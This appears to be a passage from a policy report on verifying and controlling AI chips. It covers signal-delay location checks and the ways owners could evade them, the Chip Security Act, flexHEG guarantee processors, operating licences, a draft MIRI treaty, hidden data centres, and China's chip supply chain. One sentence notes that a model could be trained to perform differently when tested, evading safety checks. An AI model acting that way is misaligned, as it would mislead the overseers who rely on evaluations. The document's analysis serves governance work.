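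Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away. A landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds. That includes the time the chip takes to prepare its answer, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light. The server would therefore have to be in the same data centre as the chip or very close to it.

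Ordinary network traffic adds further delay because it rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a data packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. If regulators used the speed of light as their limit, IAPS expects that a properly located chip would often fail to prove its location, perhaps more than half the time. The fibre limit allows more time for a reply, so more properly located chips would pass, but a dishonest owner might evade it with a radio or satellite link. Chips in one data centre share a connection, so they would tend to fail together, and a new landmark server nearby could fix this for all of them.

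### How an owner could deceive the check

A slow reply does not establish where a chip is, since the owner may have delayed it deliberately. Regulators therefore have to treat every chip that misses the time limit as unverified. Some systems instead estimate a chip's position from several delays, but these are easier to fool. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted the apparent position of a device by up to 1,000 kilometres and escaped detection 74% of the time.

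An owner near a border could use private fibre to defeat a location check that assumes normal internet delays. IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdansk, Poland, but is actually about 100 kilometres away in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The owner could lease a private fibre line between the two for roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Ten thousand H100s at $30,000 each would be worth $300 million, so the owner could easily afford it. The line would avoid the delays of the public internet, though the signal still could not exceed the physical limit on its speed.

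Stealing the chip's secret key would be more damaging, because the owner could then have another computer near the landmark server sign the replies while the chip was anywhere in the world. Owners may also be able to tamper with the firmware. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak for location tracking, so a secure system may need new chips.

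Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that location checks could be ready in as little as six months, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect two to four years. The estimates differ so widely because a basic system that catches careless smugglers would be quicker to build than one that a government could trust in a treaty.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 per H100, $12.5 million would buy only about 420 chips. Someone has already tested a simple version of the method on H100s.

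Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a landmark server. Regulators would need a register of the chips that should have come online by a certain date, and would have to investigate any that have not responded. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales.

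CSET proposes that an outside body certified by BIS run the servers, whereas Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers such as Nvidia run them. CSET's arrangement is safer because Nvidia loses a customer each time it exposes a smuggler, which gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly. CSET concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses.

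### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps officials find out whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited country. Avellar and Grunewald report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill responded in part to a congressional report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

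The committee's text lets the Department of Commerce choose how to track chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Officials could accept signal-delay checks, statements from companies or periodic on-site audits. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, has argued that audits would suit data centres that owners keep offline for security.

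The committee also gave officials and companies more time than the original bill had.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms, if suitable | Mandatory | At the department's discretion, within 2 years of the assessment |

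If Congress enacted the committee text in December 2026, exporters might not have to use the first mechanisms until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman thinks these periods are far too long, given the speed of AI progress. But they are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, awaiting a final vote. Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act had changed little in the negotiations, and described the mechanism it would require as either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

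Rehman notes that the committee text allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This may be the most useful provision for a safety regime. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty. It would be far more useful for that purpose if it included chips in the United States, but the bill covers only exports and transfers abroad.

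The Act would not give officials a way to stop a dangerous training run. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip will work. The quoted words only prevent officials from using the Act to demand such features, though the fund describes the clause as a ban on them. Giving officials the power to halt training would require separate legislation.

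### The dispute over whether tracking works

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In 2025 it and other industry groups asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation.

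Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Newsroom America summarises, that Nvidia's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster's story is therefore hard to confirm, but Nvidia's own actions support him on basic feasibility. Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use software for proving where their chips are, so it cannot easily maintain that tracking is impossible. The association is more convincing when it calls the technology untested, because a prototype on a few H100s is little evidence of how a worldwide system would cope with thousands of data centres and owners determined to cheat.

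Nvidia has also warned against features that could let outsiders control its chips. In August 2025, after the Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its products, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features. Transformer points out that location checks based on signal delay don't need a kill switch or a backdoor.

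Foreign buyers may still worry. If Nvidia can send a GPU new firmware that reports its location, it could probably send firmware that slows the GPU or stops it altogether. Buyers must trust Nvidia not to do this and the US government not to order it. Publishing the code and letting independent experts inspect it would help. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a back door that gave American officials access to private data, as an example of what to avoid.

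### Why inspections should be unpredictable

The committee text refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who says she has no legal training, worries that owners would know when to expect them. A company could borrow GPUs for the day of the visit or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. The word "periodic" does not prevent the department from requiring surprise visits, but the text does not require them, so an exporter could argue that one announced audit a year is enough.

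Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In a 2026 smuggling case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching on some of the chips and having them produce a signed attestation.

They also propose a method that avoids most visits. Officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to return them in time. The chance of catching at least one missing chip is:

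chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If 3% of the chips are missing, the chance that 100 requests will detect it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, officials need about 300 requests for the same chance. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

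For domestic safety checks, the same method could test whether a register of chips was accurate, but it would reveal little about facilities that had never been registered. The International Atomic Energy Agency had this problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared nuclear sites failed to reveal a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. It later began to combine inspections with a broader range of information about each country.

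### What a location check cannot show

A location check can correctly report where a GPU is without revealing that its user has changed. Trading Center gives the example of a data-centre operator that first rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives someone else remote access to it. The Department of Commerce introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, partly because a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips.

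Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* similarly objects that a GPU in Singapore might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. The article's conclusion that tracking creates more problems than it solves goes too far, because a chip that turns up in the wrong country is still a useful lead. But most frontier developers train their models in places where they are allowed to have the chips, so checking the location of their chips would detect almost nothing.

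Avellar and Grunewald treat the user and the purpose as needing separate checks. Sellers can search company records for hidden owners and compare a customer's stated purpose with its normal business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of that comparison as low. It would be especially weak for an AI company, since training AI models is its normal business.

The forbidden run in the earlier example used 30,000 H100s for 100 days. If the developer had bought the chips legally and installed them in a registered data centre in Texas, the chips could have passed every location check during the run. Power and utilization data, like those Fleet Intelligence collects, might show that the chips were busy throughout. But a large service answering customers' questions could keep them just as busy, so inspectors would need evidence about the computation itself.

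## Two proposals for verifying how chips are used

Two proposals would give inspectors evidence of what chips compute, which location checks cannot provide. One, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put a second processor beside each accelerator to record its computations and, if governments wished, block them. The other, a draft treaty, would gather nearly all AI chips in declared data centres and station inspectors there. Unlike export controls, both would apply to American and Chinese developers. Both also depend on the supply chain being concentrated, because a factory that secretly made ordinary accelerators could defeat either.

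### A second processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that all data and instructions pass through on their way into or out of the accelerator. It can therefore record what the accelerator does, sign the record and encrypt the results for a particular recipient. Its design would be public so that any government could check it.

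A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign a believable record. It could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The rules are part of the firmware and can change. A change might need only the owner's signature, or it might need the signatures of several governments. The guarantee processor could also require regular updates, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrived. Owners of today's Nvidia chips, by contrast, can decline an update.

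In its mildest form, flexHEG only lets an owner prove a claim about its chips to someone else, who then decides how to respond. The strictest form blocks any work that breaks the agreed rules. An owner could also lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove this to a rival. Two countries that distrust each other could take turns making such commitments, a few chips at a time.

### A training run that reaches the limit

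Suppose that governments agree to cap training at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer begins the forbidden run from the earlier example on 30,000 flexHEG devices, each as fast as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, each device performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day and the whole cluster about 10²⁴. The devices would treat the run like this:

1. The model starts as random numbers, so its record shows no computation.
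2. Each accelerator processes its share of the training data and produces a gradient. Its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt stating how many operations went into that gradient.
3. The accelerators combine their gradients to update the model, and the guarantee processors combine the receipts. The updated model carries a new total.
4. The cycle repeats for months. After 50 days the total is about 5.2 × 10²⁵.
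5. On day 97 the next update would take the total past 10²⁶, so the guarantee processors block it. The developer still has the model as it stood, but cannot train it further on these devices.

The receipts have to record where the operations came from as well as how many there were. On day 51 all 30,000 accelerators start from the same model, so every gradient's history includes the same 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the devices simply added up the totals, they would count those operations 30,000 times and stop the run immediately.

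A developer could use the final receipt to prove that a model took less than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact figure. To prove that it had not trained a forbidden model, it would show receipts for everything its chips had done, including idle time, and the amounts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity.

Developers could get around the cap in several ways. For example, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, move the model to ordinary chips and continue there. The devices could prevent this by encrypting large models so that only other approved devices can open them. If governments allow models to leave the devices, Petrie and colleagues suggest setting a conservative limit, because they doubt that such tricks would help a developer more than ten times as much computation would.

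A developer could instead train ten models with 10²⁵ operations each and send every question to whichever model handled it best. The devices would register ten permitted runs. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than one large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time. A developer could also hide computation in training data by having another large model write it. The researchers consider this problem unsolved but think a solution is likely.

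A cap is one of the easier rules to enforce, because a device can count operations. The device cannot determine whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. It also cannot apply a rule that a model must be "safe" unless someone defines a precise test for safety. FlexHEG devices could block a run from continuing until the model had passed such a test, but a developer might train the model to perform differently when tested. Petrie and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably.

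### Licences that must be renewed

Operating licences are a simpler way to control chips. A licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. To restrict a chip, a regulator only has to withhold its next licence. Sending a command to stop would be unreliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two designs. In one, from the American research organisation RAND, an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that similarly switches on processor features for paying customers. The other design, by James Petrie, places thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential piece of circuitry and counts down an allowance that only a new licence can refill.

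The blocks would take up little space. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once engineers had added protection against physical attacks, but even four times as many would be only 2% of the chip's transistors.

A licence of this kind does not measure what the chip is computing, so the regulator has to learn about a forbidden run in some other way and then wait for the licences to expire. If a developer renewed 90-day licences just before starting the run, its 30,000 chips could perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations before they stopped, over 90% of the forbidden amount. With 30-day licences, the total would fall to about 3.1 × 10²⁵. But a developer with 100,000 chips could finish the run in 29 days, before even 30-day licences expired.

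Very short licences would catch that developer too, but they would make every data centre depend on prompt renewals. To limit the damage from a missed renewal, Petrie and colleagues propose allowing some uses permanently. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster, for example, or run a model that the authorities had already approved. Regulators would have to choose these uses carefully, because they could not reliably correct a mistake later.

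### What exists and what is still research

Ansari reviewed the technical literature and rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ones most relevant to these two proposals are below.

| Mechanism | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable | Needs no new technology, but takes many inspectors |
| Recognising training from power, network and chip-activity data | Currently deployable if the data centre cooperates | 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but no systematic tests against evasion |
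| Registering each chip | Near-term | Needs an agreed system of identifiers |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | Cloud providers already use it for security |
| Counting operations securely on the chip | Requires research and development | Existing counters lack protection against tampering |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | Nobody has built one or tested it against physical attack |
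| Hardware off-switches and enforced licences | Requires research and development | Detailed designs, but no finished system |
| Runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work. The researcher did not survey engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Even so, the pattern in the ratings is plausible. The mechanisms that work today mostly need a cooperative data centre or a human visitor, while those that could replace the visitor are still in development.

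Some parts of flexHEG already exist. An H100 has counters for its operations, holds secret keys installed at the factory and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Nvidia included the security features mainly to protect cloud customers, not to withstand physical attacks by an owner. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, but Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that confidential computing could not yet cover work spread over several of them. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would be able to.

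For an early version, Petrie and colleagues suggest using a server's network card as a guarantee processor for all the accelerators inside, and protecting the server with locks, seals and cameras. This would be much quicker than redesigning the accelerator, but inspectors would have to trust hardware made without international supervision.

Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into the chip itself. Manufacturing takes roughly another half-year, so if governments agreed on a specification at the start of 2027, the first chips might ship between early 2029 and mid-2031. CNAS estimates that it would take four more years before enough of the chips were in use. A design that failed its security tests would take longer.

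Ansari fears that governments could lose their leverage before then, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and developers learn to train with fewer chips or across many sites. In the paper's scenarios, this happens between 2032 and 2036. The dates are rough, but they suggest that governments should fund the research without waiting for a crisis.

### Gathering the chips under a treaty

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to prevent it until developers can build it safely, which they think could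 take decades. This is much stricter than requiring large training runs to pass a safety test, but governments could use the same verification methods for a milder rule.

The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also ban further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations.

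Inspectors would follow the chips from production to use:

1. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. It gives a new international body a register of these chips, including serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days.
2. The body monitors the factories that make AI chips, along with their output. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a factory outside this monitoring would have to shut down. Sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would need the body's approval.
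3. A country gives 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips. It treats broken chips as working ones until the body has certified their destruction.
4. Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer shows the body its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
5. The body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.
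6. Inspectors check that the site's other chips are not doing forbidden work. If they cannot establish this, the site shuts down.

The rule on broken chips would also make it harder for a factory to pass off working dies as rejects. But closing one of TSMC's factories would be as blunt a penalty as cutting off its scanner support, because makers of phones and PCs would suffer most.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the cap, though it looks extremely low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so such a cluster would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴. That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years about 1.2 × 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 H100s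 could perform them in nine days.

For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. These restrictions go far beyond monitoring the supply chain. Nvidia could accept a register of its products and continue much as before, but limits on chip research would affect its main business, which is making faster chips.

### How inspectors could check a declared run

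Inspectors could watch a declared training run directly or check it later. Ansari describes a method in which the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between them. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. As with the random recalls of chips, 100 checks would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 3% of the segments between copies, if repeating a false segment always exposed it.

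A matching result would show that the declared training took place, but the site might also have done other work, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time. The existing methods are also not yet provably secure, so a developer might fake a segment that passed.

FlexHEG receipts could automate much of this work. Scher and colleagues want similar mechanisms in the long run, because they would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. In the meantime, they would give inspectors continuous physical access. Petrie and colleagues also expect early flexHEG devices to need occasional inspections and a register of owners and locations. The proposals therefore differ more in what they would ask companies to do first than in the mechanisms they would eventually use.

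| | FlexHEG | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Connect accelerators to a guarantee processor and open the design to foreign experts | Submit to limits on research into faster or more efficient AI chips |
| Fabs | Make guarantee processors under close supervision and allow monitoring for unequipped AI chips | Accept monitoring of AI chips or stop production |
| Packagers and server assemblers | Seal the processors and memory in the enclosure and provide samples for inspectors to take apart | Account for every accelerator until it reaches a declared site |
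| Data centres | Install approved updates and admit occasional inspectors | Declare all but the smallest clusters, admit inspectors continuously and get approval to move chips |

Designers would have to do the most new engineering for flexHEG, and nobody could use the full version until they finished. Data centres would bear more of the treaty's daily burden, but inspectors could start with existing technology. Both proposals would require fabs to be monitored.

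### Which controls would survive a lower limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, including this draft treaty. It starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors would have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring all newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that owners had hidden.

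The eight proposals contain 15 types of measure for monitored chips, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden ones. Seven would use on-site inspectors, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Most of the proposals therefore use chokepoints mainly to count chips, and less to control who can produce more of them.

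Koopmanschap and Barten then asked which measures would still work if a dangerous model needed less computation. They expect monitoring of known chips to remain effective, because inspectors check each chip individually and can cut a site's power as a last resort. They also expect control of new production to remain workable, because so few companies can make frontier chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the fab to a declared site, or governments could halt production. Secret factories would become easier to build if simpler chips were enough, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres using those chips.

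Hidden data centres are the exception. The table lists the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe alongside the time each site would need for a forbidden run, again at 40% of peak speed.

| Size of hidden site | Visible signs | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts and a cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | Almost 10 months |
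| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt and cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost 10 months | 79 years |

With a cap of 10²⁶, inspectors would mainly need to find sites with many thousands of chips, and satellites can find most of those if nobody has disguised them. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ is much harder to enforce. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break it in a month, and the site would look like an ordinary commercial building from above. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also using informers, purchase records and intelligence agencies. These might work, but we can't tell how well from public evidence.

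The paper is an analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not track any chips or try to find a hidden site. Their figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single open-source study, in which a computer program examined satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and a government with better images might recognise smaller data centres. But disguise makes data centres harder to recognise, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

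They also assume that governments carry out the measures successfully. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. For example, cutting a site's power is a reliable last resort only if the host government allows it.

Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in production control is justified only if inspectors track individual chips rather than compare totals. The chips for the forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations took 600 wafers, but a run of 10²⁴ in the same time would need only 300 H100s, or six wafers. No factory count is accurate enough to show that six wafers are missing from a year's output of several million. Even with tracking of individual chips, they acknowledge that thieves could more easily take enough chips in transit.

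### Tampering and hidden flaws

Petrie and colleagues accept that early flexHEG devices might not be secure enough to stop a government from tampering with its own chips. Ansari replies that the devices need not be perfect. A state might defeat the protection on one chip, but defeating it on thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors who examined a sample could find the damage. The aim would be to make tampering detectable, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

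That reply works better for high limits than for low ones. A developer would have to tamper with 30,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 300 for a run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time. If governments lowered the limit as training methods improved, they would need stronger enclosures or more frequent inspections.

A flaw added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. This is one reason flexHEG would need supervision at fabs and packaging plants even if its enclosure were excellent. Inspectors could take finished devices apart and compare them with the published design.

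Foreign buyers, who already have to trust Nvidia's firmware, might suspect that an American guarantee processor contained a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take this risk seriously in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and note that experts can miss such flaws even in a public design.

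They suggest that rival countries could probably adapt existing software and processor designs, which experts can check after the fact. The enclosure is harder to check, so the countries might have to design it together and justify every choice to each other. If the countries could not cooperate, each side could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock unless the two processors agreed, so a flaw in one could not let forbidden work through. The extra components would perhaps raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from $1,500 to $3,000 for a $30,000 chip.

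Two processors would not solve the whole problem. If the device locks when the processors disagree, either side could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger in letting one side make the guarantee processors for the other. Buyers in third countries would also have to trust that the two sides would not work together against them. Reviewing and designing the parts together seems better, though it would take more cooperation than the rivals have shown so far.

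### Secrecy and control over everyone's computing

Developers have good reason to hide their code, training data and models from competitors. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside data centres in each other's countries. They could study a developer's code and data under supervision, but could not take data or storage devices away. They could still remember what they saw, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information.

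FlexHEG would do better on this point, because its devices could confirm that a run had stayed below the limit while keeping the model, the data and even the exact amount of computation secret. Researchers have also used existing confidential computing to test a model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the tester. But some questions are too vague for a device to answer, so an inspector would have to look at more detailed records. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

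The most troubling objection is that whoever controls the rules could control much of the world's computing. A government able to withhold licences could shut down a foreign rival, the servers of a newspaper that criticises it, or an inconvenient research group. Even a simple register of chips could help an oppressive government find its targets.

Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring several major states to approve each rule, and by guaranteeing some uses that no government could switch off. They also point out that flexHEG devices set up only to prove claims would give states no new power to stop anyone's work. This setup is the safest for a first agreement, although it would leave enforcement to courts, inspectors and diplomacy. Under shared approval, if devices needed an update every three months and one government refused to sign, the world's AI chips could stop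 or fall back to their guaranteed uses.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could control a superintelligent system. This argument will persuade readers who expect such a system soon. Others could accept that advanced AI needs oversight and still reject a treaty that monitors researchers, restricts what they may study and allows sanctions on countries outside it. The draft also permits cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on sites developing superintelligence.

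Any country that makes its own chips could also leave an agreement by going back to ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to study when a country would benefit from leaving. The model suggests that an agreement can last if a defector would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, governments see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without an agreement, and they do not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the value of the agreement.

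A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on these numbers. Let the agreement be worth 1, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0:

value of leaving = chance of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of victory

At the limits of the model, leaving is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so leaving and staying are almost equally attractive. If a government values victory at 2 instead of 1.5, leaving is worth 1.35 and the agreement fails. If inspectors then detect the violation early enough to cut the chance of winning to 50%, leaving is worth 0.9 and the government is better off staying.

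## China's own chip supply chain

China is building a supply chain that could support frontier training without ASML's EUV scanners, TSMC's factories or Korean memory. Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT is starting to make the high-bandwidth memory. The chain still produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia supplies, and it relies on foreign machines and stockpiled parts. But it already makes enough chips for some very large training runs, and no rule on Nvidia or TSMC would cover those chips.

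### Huawei and its rivals

Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and similar memory bandwidth, according to a 2026 study by Epoch AI. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so Huawei is roughly four years behind. It tries to compensate by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The last column of the table divides Huawei's total according to each chip's speed.

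| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, but slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide about 43% of the computing power. The 950PR mainly suits the first stage of answering a query, which needs less memory bandwidth. That leaves 240,000 training chips with Chinese memory, equal to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

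This is a tiny share but a large number of chips. By their specifications, 60,000 of these 950DTs match the 30,000 H100s in the forbidden run from the earlier example, so a year's output could support four such runs at once. If Huawei's less mature software halved the chips' utilization, that output could still support two.

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design AI chips. Fifteen Chinese designers compete for SMIC's advanced production capacity. Liang and Li (2026) consider that capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

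### SMIC's fabrication without EUV

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, using DUV scanners and multiple patterning. Epoch AI's figures put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin GPU. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found denser circuits than before but a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

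By the industry's rule of thumb, three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more, the lithography expert Chris Mack explains in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Designers can leave more space around each feature to allow for misaligned exposures, but then fewer chips fit on a wafer. Mack doubts that a 3-nanometre process could be economic without EUV.

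An example from Epoch AI gives a rough idea of SMIC's yields: a 137-square-millimetre phone chip of which 70% work. By the yield formula from the section on TSMC, this implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density would give these results for larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Each of the two dies in an Ascend 950 | About 400 mm² | 35% |
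| Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die near the largest size a scanner can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

The 70% is an assumption, but the resulting 35% for the Ascend 950 is close to the 40% that industry insiders report for SMIC. The table also suggests why Huawei switched to smaller dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. The smaller dies roughly double the yield, but the 950 has less silicon and a lower peak speed than the 910C.

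SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei's Ascend 950s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which about 50 would work at a 35% yield. If 80% of packages also work, Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 54,000 wafers a year, or 4,500 a month, which is a tenth of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025.

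The rest has to serve phone makers and the other AI designers, so SMIC may still turn customers away. SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chip, ran at 97.3% of capacity overall in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month and half a million by 2030, and that Huawei is adding two plants of its own.

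### Memory from CXMT

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both think memory limits Huawei more than fabrication does. Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US export control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on smugglers and Chinese makers, mainly CXMT.

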